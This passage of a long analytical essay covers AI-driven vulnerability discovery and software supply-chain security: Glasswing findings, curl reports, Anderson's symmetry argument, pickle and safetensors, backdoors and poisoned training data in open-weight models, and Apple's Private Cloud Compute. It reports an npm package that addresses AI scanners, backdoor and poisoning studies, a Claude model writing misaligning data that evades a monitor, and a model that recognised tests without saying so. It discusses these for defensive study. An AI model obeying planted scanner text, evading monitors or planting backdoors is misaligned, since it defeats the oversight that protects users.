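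VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published a harsher assessment in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It also counted 217 fixes, but that figure covers only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 covers all the patches Anthropic knows of. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and concluded that VulnCheck's criticism is partly valid and partly a misreading of the figures. Cornelißen also notes that outsiders cannot measure what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

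The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suggests, or that maintainers repaired the dangerous ones first.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. To measure exploitation, the research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

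Epoch AI counted published vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations because the best models had already nearly solved the available benchmarks for finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, the organisations had also begun to spend far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

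Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain and perhaps lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. It hardly matters to users of open-source software whether the flaws were found because of a better model or a bigger budget. The difference matters more for predicting what attackers can do, since they can also pay to run an older model for longer.

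### Slop and sound reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a tool and library for transferring data, have received AI-generated reports that vary widely in quality. In July 2025 their leader, Daniel Stenberg, complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI "slop", meaning fluent descriptions of problems that did not exist. Only about one in twenty of all the year's reports had identified a real vulnerability. A few months later the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of suspected faults found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. His reports were more useful largely because he knew how to choose the tools and check their output.

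Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and reported four false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools the project had already used. But if several earlier scanners had already cleared curl of most of its findable flaws, the low count would be a sign that AI review had worked there.

Outside review became the bottleneck, and in October Anthropic began to offer OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explained that the service sends the model's reports, without human review, to projects that opt in. By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of these reports by early November. Its maintainers, who now do the sorting that Anthropic used to pay for, had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet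 assessed nine. So about a quarter of the assessed reports described a vulnerability, compared with the 94.2% that the outside firms confirmed elsewhere. Curl is an unusually hard target, though, and some of the rejected reports may still describe ordinary bugs.

Accurate reports also create work for maintainers. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. At that point, projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Companies that used another Claude model to scan their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies had paid staff and did not need to coordinate with outsiders.

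### Anderson's symmetry argument

Attackers can use a model to search public code for flaws as easily as defenders can. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, anything that makes flaws easier to find helps both sides equally.

The argument starts from models of how software becomes more reliable with testing. Suppose that testers come across a particular flaw at an average rate of *ε* per hour. The chance that it is still there after *t* hours is e^(−*εt*), so the flaws that are easy to trigger disappear first. In a large, well-tested program, the number of flaws with a rate near *ε* is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*, which means that there are many more obscure flaws than obvious ones. Adding up the rates of all the flaws that remain gives

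*E* = ∫ *ε* × (*K*/*ε*) × e^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K*/*t*

Here *E* is the hourly rate at which further testing finds flaws, and *K* depends on how good the code initially was. Doubling the testing only halves *E*. With *K* = 1, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing before the next flaw takes an average of 10,000 hours to find.

Now suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw *λ* times harder to find. An attacker without the source needs *λ* times as long. But if the defenders also had to work without it, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/*λ* hours with the source, and left more flaws behind. The attacker's success rate is then *K*/(*t*/*λ*) × 1/*λ* = *K*/*t*, exactly as before. A later chapter, by Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that *λ* is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. With *λ* = 4 and 10,000 hours of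 testing, the possibilities are:

| Who reads the source | Defenders' testing, in hours with source | Attacker's average time to a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Neither side | 2,500 | 10,000 hours |
| Only defenders | 10,000 | 40,000 hours |
| Only attackers | 2,500 | 2,500 hours |

The last row describes a public project whose users never read the code, so they face all the risks of openness without the benefit.

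Anderson did not think that real systems are equivalent. The result assumes many independent flaws that people find at random and fix immediately. He offered it to help identify the conditions that matter, and noted one sign that something else also affected security. Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, and so presumably far more testing, yet both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year.

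### What breaks the symmetry

The formula describes the long run, but a new AI model is a sudden change. Suppose that people have tested a program for 10,000 hours when a model appears that searches ten times faster than they do. If attackers get it first, their average time to find a flaw drops from 10,000 hours to 1,000. If defenders first run it for 1,000 hours, they add the equivalent of 10,000 human hours of testing, and the attackers' average rises to 2,000 hours. Defenders would have to run the model for 9,000 hours to bring that average back to 10,000. They could do that in four days with 100 copies, if the copies did not duplicate one another's work and every flaw was fixed immediately.

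This is a reason to give defenders early access, as Glasswing did, but the head start is short. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different models increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027 the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for others. VulnCheck's figures support this, with findings marked as duplicates rising from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Part of that rise may be due to record-keeping, because Anthropic updates its ledger in large batches.

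The shorter deadline puts more pressure on the maintainers who are already behind. Anthropic offers them suggested patches and says it will agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. But if a project cannot keep up, publication after 30 days gives attackers a description of an unpatched flaw. Waiting longer is safer only if attackers have not already found the flaw themselves. A patch protects users only once they install it, and the dashboard does not measure installation.

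The attacker also has less work to do, because one usable flaw is enough. Anderson's extreme example is a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker finds one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, and will almost certainly have missed the one the attacker found.

Flaws are often less independent than this. The unsafe use of pickle in inference servers was one mistake repeated many times, and once Oligo had described it, anyone could search for other instances. No volunteer would search thousands of projects for such a mistake, but a model can, and the search helps attackers or defenders depending on who runs it first.

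Attackers and defenders also differ in how much they gain from exploit development, the skill in which Epoch AI found the clearest jump. Attackers probably gain more, because they need a working exploit, whereas a maintainer can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. A working exploit still helps defenders by proving that a reported flaw is real.

### Projects that closed their source

Two organisations concluded in 2026 that their code was safer in private. One was the scheduling company Cal.com, which ended five years of open-source development on 14 April but kept a separate open version for hobbyists. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, compared open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He also complained that each AI scanner reported different vulnerabilities, so nobody could say what was secure. On 15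 April he declared on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead", FOSS Force reported.

In early May NHS England, which runs England's health service, told its staff to remove several hundred repositories from public view. This followed vulnerability reports from Project Glasswing, according to Willison's *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026). Saif Abed, a health-security consultant, called it "a sensible temporary step" but wanted a published assessment of the threat to follow, as quoted in Digital Health's *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026).

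Critics raised several objections to the closures. Eden (2026), in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*, pointed out that others had already copied the code and that AI tools can also analyse compiled programs and probe websites. In Anderson's terms, *λ* falls towards 1 as models get better at working without the source, so hiding the source gains little. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, found no published threat model and no evidence that the closures had taken a meaningful advantage away from attackers. Replying to Cal.com, It's FOSS observed that defenders can use the same tools, as a Linux maintainer already does to find and patch kernel bugs.

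The British government's guidance, published on 14 May, was more measured. The Government Digital Service's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* accepts that published code can modestly speed up an attacker's analysis, and that AI may increase the effect. It treats weaknesses in the system and slow repairs as the main risk, and recommends that departments keep code open by default. In late November, however, *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported that NHS England was still withdrawing code, although its own standard requires new code to be open.

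Cal.com has the better case of the two. Its production code had already diverged from the public version, so old copies are less useful to an attacker, and because it runs a hosted service, it doesn't distribute compiled programs for attackers to analyse. But closing the code doesn't move Cal.com to the "only defenders" row of the table unless its own staff search as hard as outsiders would have. Every scanner finds something different, which is a reason to want more searchers. Anderson noticed the same with human testers, who often find new bugs quickly in software that a colleague has tested until it seemed reliable.

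### Malicious updates

Nearly all the evidence so far is about accidental flaws. To detect a malicious update, a model has to judge the author's intent. It also has to read the published package, not just the source code, which was clean in both LiteLLM attacks.

Models do well on published packages already known to be malicious. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2025), Nusrat Zahan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 5,115 npm packages, of which 2,180 were malicious. Of the packages GPT-4 flagged, 99% were malicious. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of malicious packages caught, was 97%. These figures imply that it caught about 95% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the harmless ones.

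Those are good results, but 43% of the test packages were malicious. If attackers had tampered with 10 of 100,000 new releases, as in the earlier rebuilding example, the same error rates would give 9 or 10 correct alarms and about 700 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 75 would be a real attack. That is far better than the 1 in 8,000 for a byte-for-byte rebuild, and a registry could combine the two checks. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

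Known malware is also an easy sample because someone has already caught it. A registry that scans every upload has a reason to use cheaper models, at least for a first pass, but they may miss more, as GPT-5 mini did with the XZ backdoor.

Attackers can also test a package before publishing it, using the same commercial models that defenders use, and rewrite it until none of them flags it. Some have tried the cruder method of addressing the scanner directly. In late 2025, the security company Koi found an npm package, disguised as an add-on for the code checker ESLint, that contained a sentence telling AI scanners the code was legitimate. A model that reads code as text can mistake part of the code for an instruction, so a scanner needs to treat everything in the package, including the comments, as untrusted.

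## Open-weight models and what publication does not reveal

The largest files in an AI system usually hold the model's weights, which neither people nor AI reviewers can read the way they read source code. A company running an open-weight model such as Qwen or DeepSeek-R1 typically downloads it from Hugging Face, a website with more than two million models. The download can have three parts, and each needs a different check.

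| Part | What it is | Can it run commands while loading? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading code | Python files that describe an unusual model design | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes |
| File format | The container that stores the weights | Yes for pickle, no for safetensors | Yes, with simple tools |
| Weights | Billions of numbers | No, but they determine the model's answers | No |

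### Pickle and safetensors

PyTorch usually saves weights in pickle, the Python format behind the flaws in the inference servers, so a malicious model file can run an attacker's commands as soon as somebody loads it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load models from people and organisations they trust, and the Hugging Face website lists the functions each pickle file imports.

Hugging Face also runs several scanners on uploaded files. Many of them compare a file's imports with a list of dangerous functions, and *PickleBall* (2025) showed that these lists have gaps, as SGLang's filter did. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code in a file is not always malicious, so a scanner can't simply reject every file that contains it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) judged that people who download public models have "little to no protection".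 In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun) tested five open-source tools on 3,000 malicious files built to evade detection. The tools missed the malware in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests, and the only tool that caught every file also flagged 94% of ordinary models. Scanners probably do better on cruder malware.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default opened pickle files with a restricted loader that permits only a fixed list of functions. This is safer, but *SafePickle* (2026) cites a finding that the loader rejects about 15% of the files on Hugging Face. Users who need one of those files can switch the protection off. Before version 2.6, the loader also had a serious flaw that let a malicious file run commands.

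Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. The file begins with a short table in JSON, and the rest is raw numbers. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers at two bytes each, the table gives the grid's name, number type and shape, and the position of its 2,000,000 bytes. The loader copies those bytes into memory and has nothing to execute. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes an outside audit that found no flaw that would let a file run code. The format began at Hugging Face and moved in April 2026 to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts vLLM (Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026)).

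Safetensors is about as close to a complete fix as this field has. It protects the machine that loads the model, but it doesn't affect how the model then behaves.

### Remote loading code

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code that uses them. For common designs, that code is already in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. Developers of a new design can instead put their own Python files next to the weights. Transformers will run those files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then has the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so it can read documents, collect passwords and open network connections.

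In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share of downloads that include such code could be quite different, because a few models account for much of the use. Their example of a model loaded this way is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open-weight models.

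Loading code is ordinary source code, so a competent person can read it. Siddiq and colleagues also tried three automatic tools. Bandit raised at least one warning in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its warnings concerned `assert`, a harmless-looking Python statement that developers use to check assumptions. The scanners built for model files reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, since they mainly look inside the weight files. A user who sees that Hugging Face has marked the weights as safe therefore learns nothing about the Python files beside them.

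Those files can also change after someone has reviewed them. By default, Transformers fetches the newest version of a repository, so an attacker who takes over a developer's account can replace the code for later downloads. Users can prevent this by specifying the hash of the commit they reviewed, much as a lock file does for packages.

### Why weights are not readable as source

Reading every weight in an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, would take about 250 years at one weight per second, and the reader would learn almost nothing. Unlike a line of source code, which has named variables and does one identifiable thing, a single weight has no name and affects many different answers. Each answer also depends on billions of weights together.

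*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a passage in which early researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, compared their task to turning a compiled program back into source code. The comparison makes models seem easier to understand than they are, because somebody wrote and understood the program's source code, while nobody wrote down the rules a model follows.

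Comparing versions of a model doesn't help much either. Freund could trace the XZ backdoor to an added line in a build script. But further training usually changes a large share of a model's weights slightly, whether it was meant to improve the model's German or to hide a backdoor.

### Backdoors in weights

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. They considered the case where a customer pays somebody else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

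"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows that a trainer can backdoor any classifier by adding a hidden check for a digital signature. Only inputs with a valid signature trigger the backdoor, so a customer limited to submitting inputs and seeing the outputs would have to forge a signature to discover it. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as much of internet security does.

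Someone with the weights can inspect the model as well as submit inputs, so they might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result for this case, covering methods in which part of the model consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. A malicious trainer can choose numbers that look random but contain a backdoor. Finding it, even with the weights and all the training data, would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. Developers do not train today's language models this way, so the proof does not show that Qwen or Llama could contain such a backdoor. It does show that publishing a model's weights is not guaranteed to expose a backdoor in every case.

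*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a result more encouraging for defenders when attackers can only poison the training data by adding harmful examples. If an attacker trains a model on examples with and without the trigger until it can tell them apart, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that also recognises the trigger. If the trigger were too complicated for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training would also have failed. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

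The weak point is the need for labelled examples. An investigator may have some after an attack, but someone who has just downloaded a model has no reason to know even one trigger. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, which a model's publisher can always do.

### Training data that looks harmless

Publishing the training data would let outsiders search it for poison. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that they could easily miss it.

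In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave and would also pass an automatic monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since real attackers would seldom have unlimited access to the monitor they need to evade.

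A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) described stranger experiments. The researchers told Qwen3-8B always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them answered every question in English. Then the researchers added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

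Clarke and colleagues propose that the harmless data completes the backdoor by separating the name Michael from the number task. In the first 5,000 examples, the two always appear together, so nothing in training links German to the name specifically. The added examples contain the same task without any German, which leaves the name as the only possible cause of the German. An auditor who tested only the 5,000 suspicious lists would have found nothing.

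The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. In one experiment, the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. All the language models were small. With 100,000 poisoned examples, one of them, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German even without the clean data. Diluting the poisoned examples with clean data is therefore not always necessary, but it is enough to defeat a check that tests each example separately.

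Some researchers try to predict a model's behaviour from the whole dataset before training begins. The method in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicted misalignment significantly better than chance. Models trained on real data edited using these predictions often did better on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in practice.

### Reading a model's internal activity

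Researchers can learn more by observing a model as it runs than by inspecting its stored weights. As the model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents what the model has computed so far. Any outsider can record the activations of an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model cannot record its activations.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate them into words:

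1. The first copy receives the activations and writes a description in ordinary language.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry real information.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. AI agents with this tool also did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data. The researchers published versions for popular open models. But the training rewards good reconstructions, not truthful descriptions, so a description can sound right and still be wrong.

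Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code and an online demonstration for reading the concepts that an open-weight Qwen model represents in its middle layers. A small study on the forum LessWrong, *emergent misalignment evident in activations at low*, mixed different amounts of bad medical advice into training data. Signs of misalignment appeared in the activations when 5% of the data was bad, but the best behavioural tests detected misalignment only at 50% or more.

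Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, weights are far easier to understand than the field had believed. Knowing what a neuron usually responds to would still not reveal how the model reacts to a trigger that nobody has tried.

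Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both lowered their ambitions for interpretability. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team moved away from fully reverse-engineering models during 2025. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, though Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main defence.

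### Open weights and fully open models

Most open-weight releases include the finished model but little information about how it was made. The non-profit institute Ai2 publishes much more about its OLMo models, including the training data. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024, requires more disclosure than most open-weight releases provide, but less than Ai2 provides for OLMo.

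| Component | Typical open-weight release | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Code to run the model | Usually | Required | Yes |
| Code to prepare data and train | Rarely complete | Required | Yes |
| Training data | No | Detailed description, and where to get any data that others can obtain | Yes |
| Weights saved during training | Rarely | Mentioned as an example | Yes |

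The definition also requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. Llama's licence fails this test because it restricts some uses, as well as use by very large companies. The data must be described well enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but the definition lets developers withhold the data itself, partly because privacy and copyright law can forbid them to share it. Critics object that nobody can study a system fully without its data. They are clearly right about detecting poisoned data, because a description of a dataset would not reveal a few thousand bad examples that the person who wrote it had overlooked or planted.

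OLMo's users can search the documents it was trained on, and Ai2 provides a tool, OlmoTrace, that finds passages in them matching a model's answer word for word. But nobody can read all of them. OLMo 2's largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which would take 300 million hours to read at 20,000 tokens an hour, roughly a normal reading speed.

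### Could an outsider rebuild the weights?

With the data and code, an outsider could in principle repeat the training, as Debian's rebuilders repeat the compilation of a package. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so the cost for OLMo 2's largest model is easy to estimate:

1. 6 × 32 billion parameters × 6 trillion tokens is about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. If a modern GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, this takes 800,000 GPU-hours.
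3. At $2 an hour, the bill is $1.6 million, before any failed attempts.

A government or a large company could pay that, but volunteers could not. Training the largest open-weight models costs considerably more.

An outsider who paid to repeat the training would probably still get different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and the order can change from run to run or with the number of GPUs. Each small difference affects the next training step, and after many thousands of steps the two models have noticeably different weights.

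PyTorch has settings that force a fixed order but somewhat reduce speed, and its documentation does not guarantee identical results across versions or types of hardware. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh obtained identical weights on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU by recording how certain numbers were rounded. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, while OLMo 2's largest has about 270 times as many.

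If retraining a model does not produce identical weights, an outsider has to decide how large a difference to accept. A backdoor triggered by one rare phrase could go unnoticed within the normal variation between two untampered training runs. If the published data was poisoned, even an exact repeat of the training would reproduce the backdoor, just as rebuilding XZ from its tarball reproduced its backdoor.

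Saved intermediate weights make a cheaper check possible. If a developer published 500 evenly spaced sets, together with the other settings needed to resume training, an auditor could repeat a single interval for about $3,200, and small rounding differences would have less time to grow. However, an audit of 50 random intervals would cost $160,000 and still miss tampering confined to one interval nine times out of ten.

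### What a model signature proves

Since outsiders can hardly rebuild the weights, users depend on knowing who published them. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in one document and signs it with a stored key or through Sigstore. A user's computer later recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

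A valid signature shows that no files have been changed, added or removed since the signer signed them. Checking signatures would expose tampering by an attacker who took over a developer's Hugging Face account but didn't have the signing key. It would not stop what Siddiq and colleagues call a malicious fork, in which somebody publishes an altered copy of a popular model under another name. That person can sign the copy with their own key, so users have to know whose signature to expect.

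The signature also doesn't show which data or code produced the weights. A developer who has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will sign it in good faith.

### The closed layer beneath PyTorch

Even a fully open model such as OLMo usually runs on NVIDIA hardware, and much of NVIDIA's software is closed.

| Component | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel modules of the driver | Connect the operating system to the GPU | Public since 2022 |
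| NCCL | Moves data between GPUs | Public |
| CUTLASS | Building blocks for matrix calculations | Public |
| cuBLAS | Ready-made matrix calculations | Binary only |
| cuDNN | Ready-made neural-network calculations | Binary only, apart from a thin outer layer |
| User-space CUDA driver | Loads programs onto the GPU and starts them | Binary only |
| ptxas | Translates programs into the GPU's machine code | Binary only |
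| GPU firmware | Manages the chip itself | Binary only |

A model multiplies pairs of large matrices many times for every word. For each multiplication, the Python code calls a PyTorch function, and a reader can follow that call through PyTorch's public C++ code to the line that passes the matrices to cuBLAS. The source code of cuBLAS is not public, so the reader cannot see which of its many methods cuBLAS uses, in what order it adds the numbers, or whether it contains a memory error of the kind that made Heartbleed possible.

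Testing closes part of this gap. Anyone can repeat the multiplication on an ordinary processor and compare the results, allowing for rounding. This would catch a library that generally gives wrong results, but not one that does so only for rare inputs.

Developers can also avoid cuBLAS by writing their own GPU programs, for example with CUTLASS. Their code still normally passes through ptxas, a compiler that nobody can inspect, so Thompson's problem remains. Wheeler's double-compiling test can't help because ptxas has no published source. AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor, publishes the source of most of its equivalent libraries, but its GPUs also need closed firmware.

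I know of no public evidence that NVIDIA's libraries contain a backdoor.

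## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A company that downloads an open-weight model can at least examine the files it runs, but users of a cloud AI service can't, because the software runs on the provider's computers. Even if the provider publishes its source code, users can't tell whether its servers run that code or a version altered to record their questions.

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service for requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. A PCC server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so encryption alone cannot keep the request private. Apple therefore designed the servers to delete each request after answering it. To give users evidence that a server will do this, Apple made their devices check the server's software before sending anything.

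### From a software image to an encrypted request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design:

1. For every release, Apple computes measurements, which are hashes of all the code that runs on a server, and enters them in a public transparency log. It also publishes the software images, which contain that code in compiled form.
2. Apple photographs each server's components during manufacture, seals the machine and inspects it again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, which depend on its Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects secrets.
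3. When a device needs PCC, it makes contact through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. It receives a list of some of the available servers.
4. Each server supplies a remote attestation, a signed statement from its hardware of which software it is running, together with a public key. (A provenance attestation, by contrast, describes how somebody built a file.)
5. The device checks the server's certificate and looks for the measurements in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass both checks can read it.
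6. One of these servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Each restart also replaces the storage keys, which makes anything left on the server's data volume unreadable.

The servers have no remote login, so Apple's administrators cannot look inside a running one, even during a breakdown.

The log is a Merkle tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root can detect the change. The device also needs little data or computation to check that the log contains a particular release. For a log of 1,024 entries, the operator has to supply only ten hashes, one for each level of the tree.

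### What Apple publishes

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, lists the material available to outsiders.

| Material | Public? |
|---|---|
| Measurements of the server code | Yes, in the log |
| Software images | Yes, in compiled form |
| Research environment | Yes, for Macs with Apple's own chips and at least 16 GB of memory |
| Source code | Selected security components, under a limited-use licence |
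| Means of rebuilding the images from source | No |
| The models that answer users' requests | No; the research environment comes with demonstration models |

The research environment runs the server software in a virtual machine, where researchers can modify and debug it. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that can run any code on a server with any permissions, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

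An image can appear up to 90 days after its measurements enter the log. Devices may therefore send requests to software that no outsider has yet been able to read. Apple could not later publish a different image in its place, because the hashes would not match.

### Compiled code and source code

In the attacks on XZ Utils and LiteLLM, the source code in the repository was cleaner than the files that users installed. PCC largely avoids this problem, because researchers examine the same compiled software that the servers run. But compiled software is much harder to read, and it lacks the programmers' comments and the history of who changed what. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) points out that Apple's images also lack symbols, the labels that name a program's functions.

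A skilled researcher can still work out what a compiled function does, and AI models are making this easier. The selected source code helps too, but without a reproducible build nobody can confirm that an image was built from it. *Sharing without Showing* (2024) describes a data-analysis system that has a reproducible build. Its users can read the source, compile it themselves, and use remote attestation to confirm that the server runs the result.

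Open-source software that runs on someone else's server without attestation has the opposite weakness. Anyone can easily read the code, but users have no evidence that the server is running it.

### Errors in the token checks

Dittmar and colleagues examined the part of PCC that runs on Apple's devices and sent altered requests to the live service. They focused on the tokens that admit a device to PCC. A device first obtains a long-lived token, which it exchanges for one-time tokens, one for each request. Blind signatures prevent Apple from linking a token to the person who received it. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, compares this to an arcade, where a machine accepts a valid coin without identifying who bought it.

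The live service did not behave as Apple had described:

- The researchers could use the same "one-time" token between two and five times.
- PCC accepted a long-lived token from one device with one-time tokens from another, although Apple's documentation said it checked that they belonged together.
- The servers did not check the signature on the long-lived token. Apple's published source code contains this check, but it appeared to be switched off.

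None of these errors let the researchers read anyone's requests, and an attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token. But someone who had read only the published source would have wrongly concluded that the servers verified the signature. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is weak evidence that the servers store nothing, because a server could store requests without using them in later answers.

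### Approved software that keeps data

A device can confirm that a server runs approved software, but not that the software is harmless. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with a small imitation of PCC. The paper is about Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photograph is genuine, which sends the camera's raw pixels to PCC.

Husain and Nguyen wrote two server programs that resized photographs and entered both in a test log. The second program also secretly kept a gradient, the list of adjustments that training on the photograph would make to a model. Both programs passed the client's checks and returned identical files for all 27 photographs.

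The gradient was enough to reconstruct a small version of each picture. In the simple model used, the adjustment to each weight was a pixel's value multiplied by a number that was the same for every pixel, and the second program stored that number as well. If the number is 0.5 and two adjustments are 0.1 and 0.4, dividing by it gives pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8. For a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, the gradient took up about 48 kilobytes, and the reconstruction was exact apart from rounding.

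The experiment does not suggest that Apple does this. It also omits an important part of Apple's system. The test client saw only hashes, but researchers can inspect Apple's images and might find the extra code. On a real PCC server, the program would also need a way to get the data out, and Apple lets only predefined logs and metrics leave. Husain and Nguyen recommend that independent reviewers check these storage and communication permissions. Users therefore still depend on somebody reading the code, as they do with open-source software.

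### Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips

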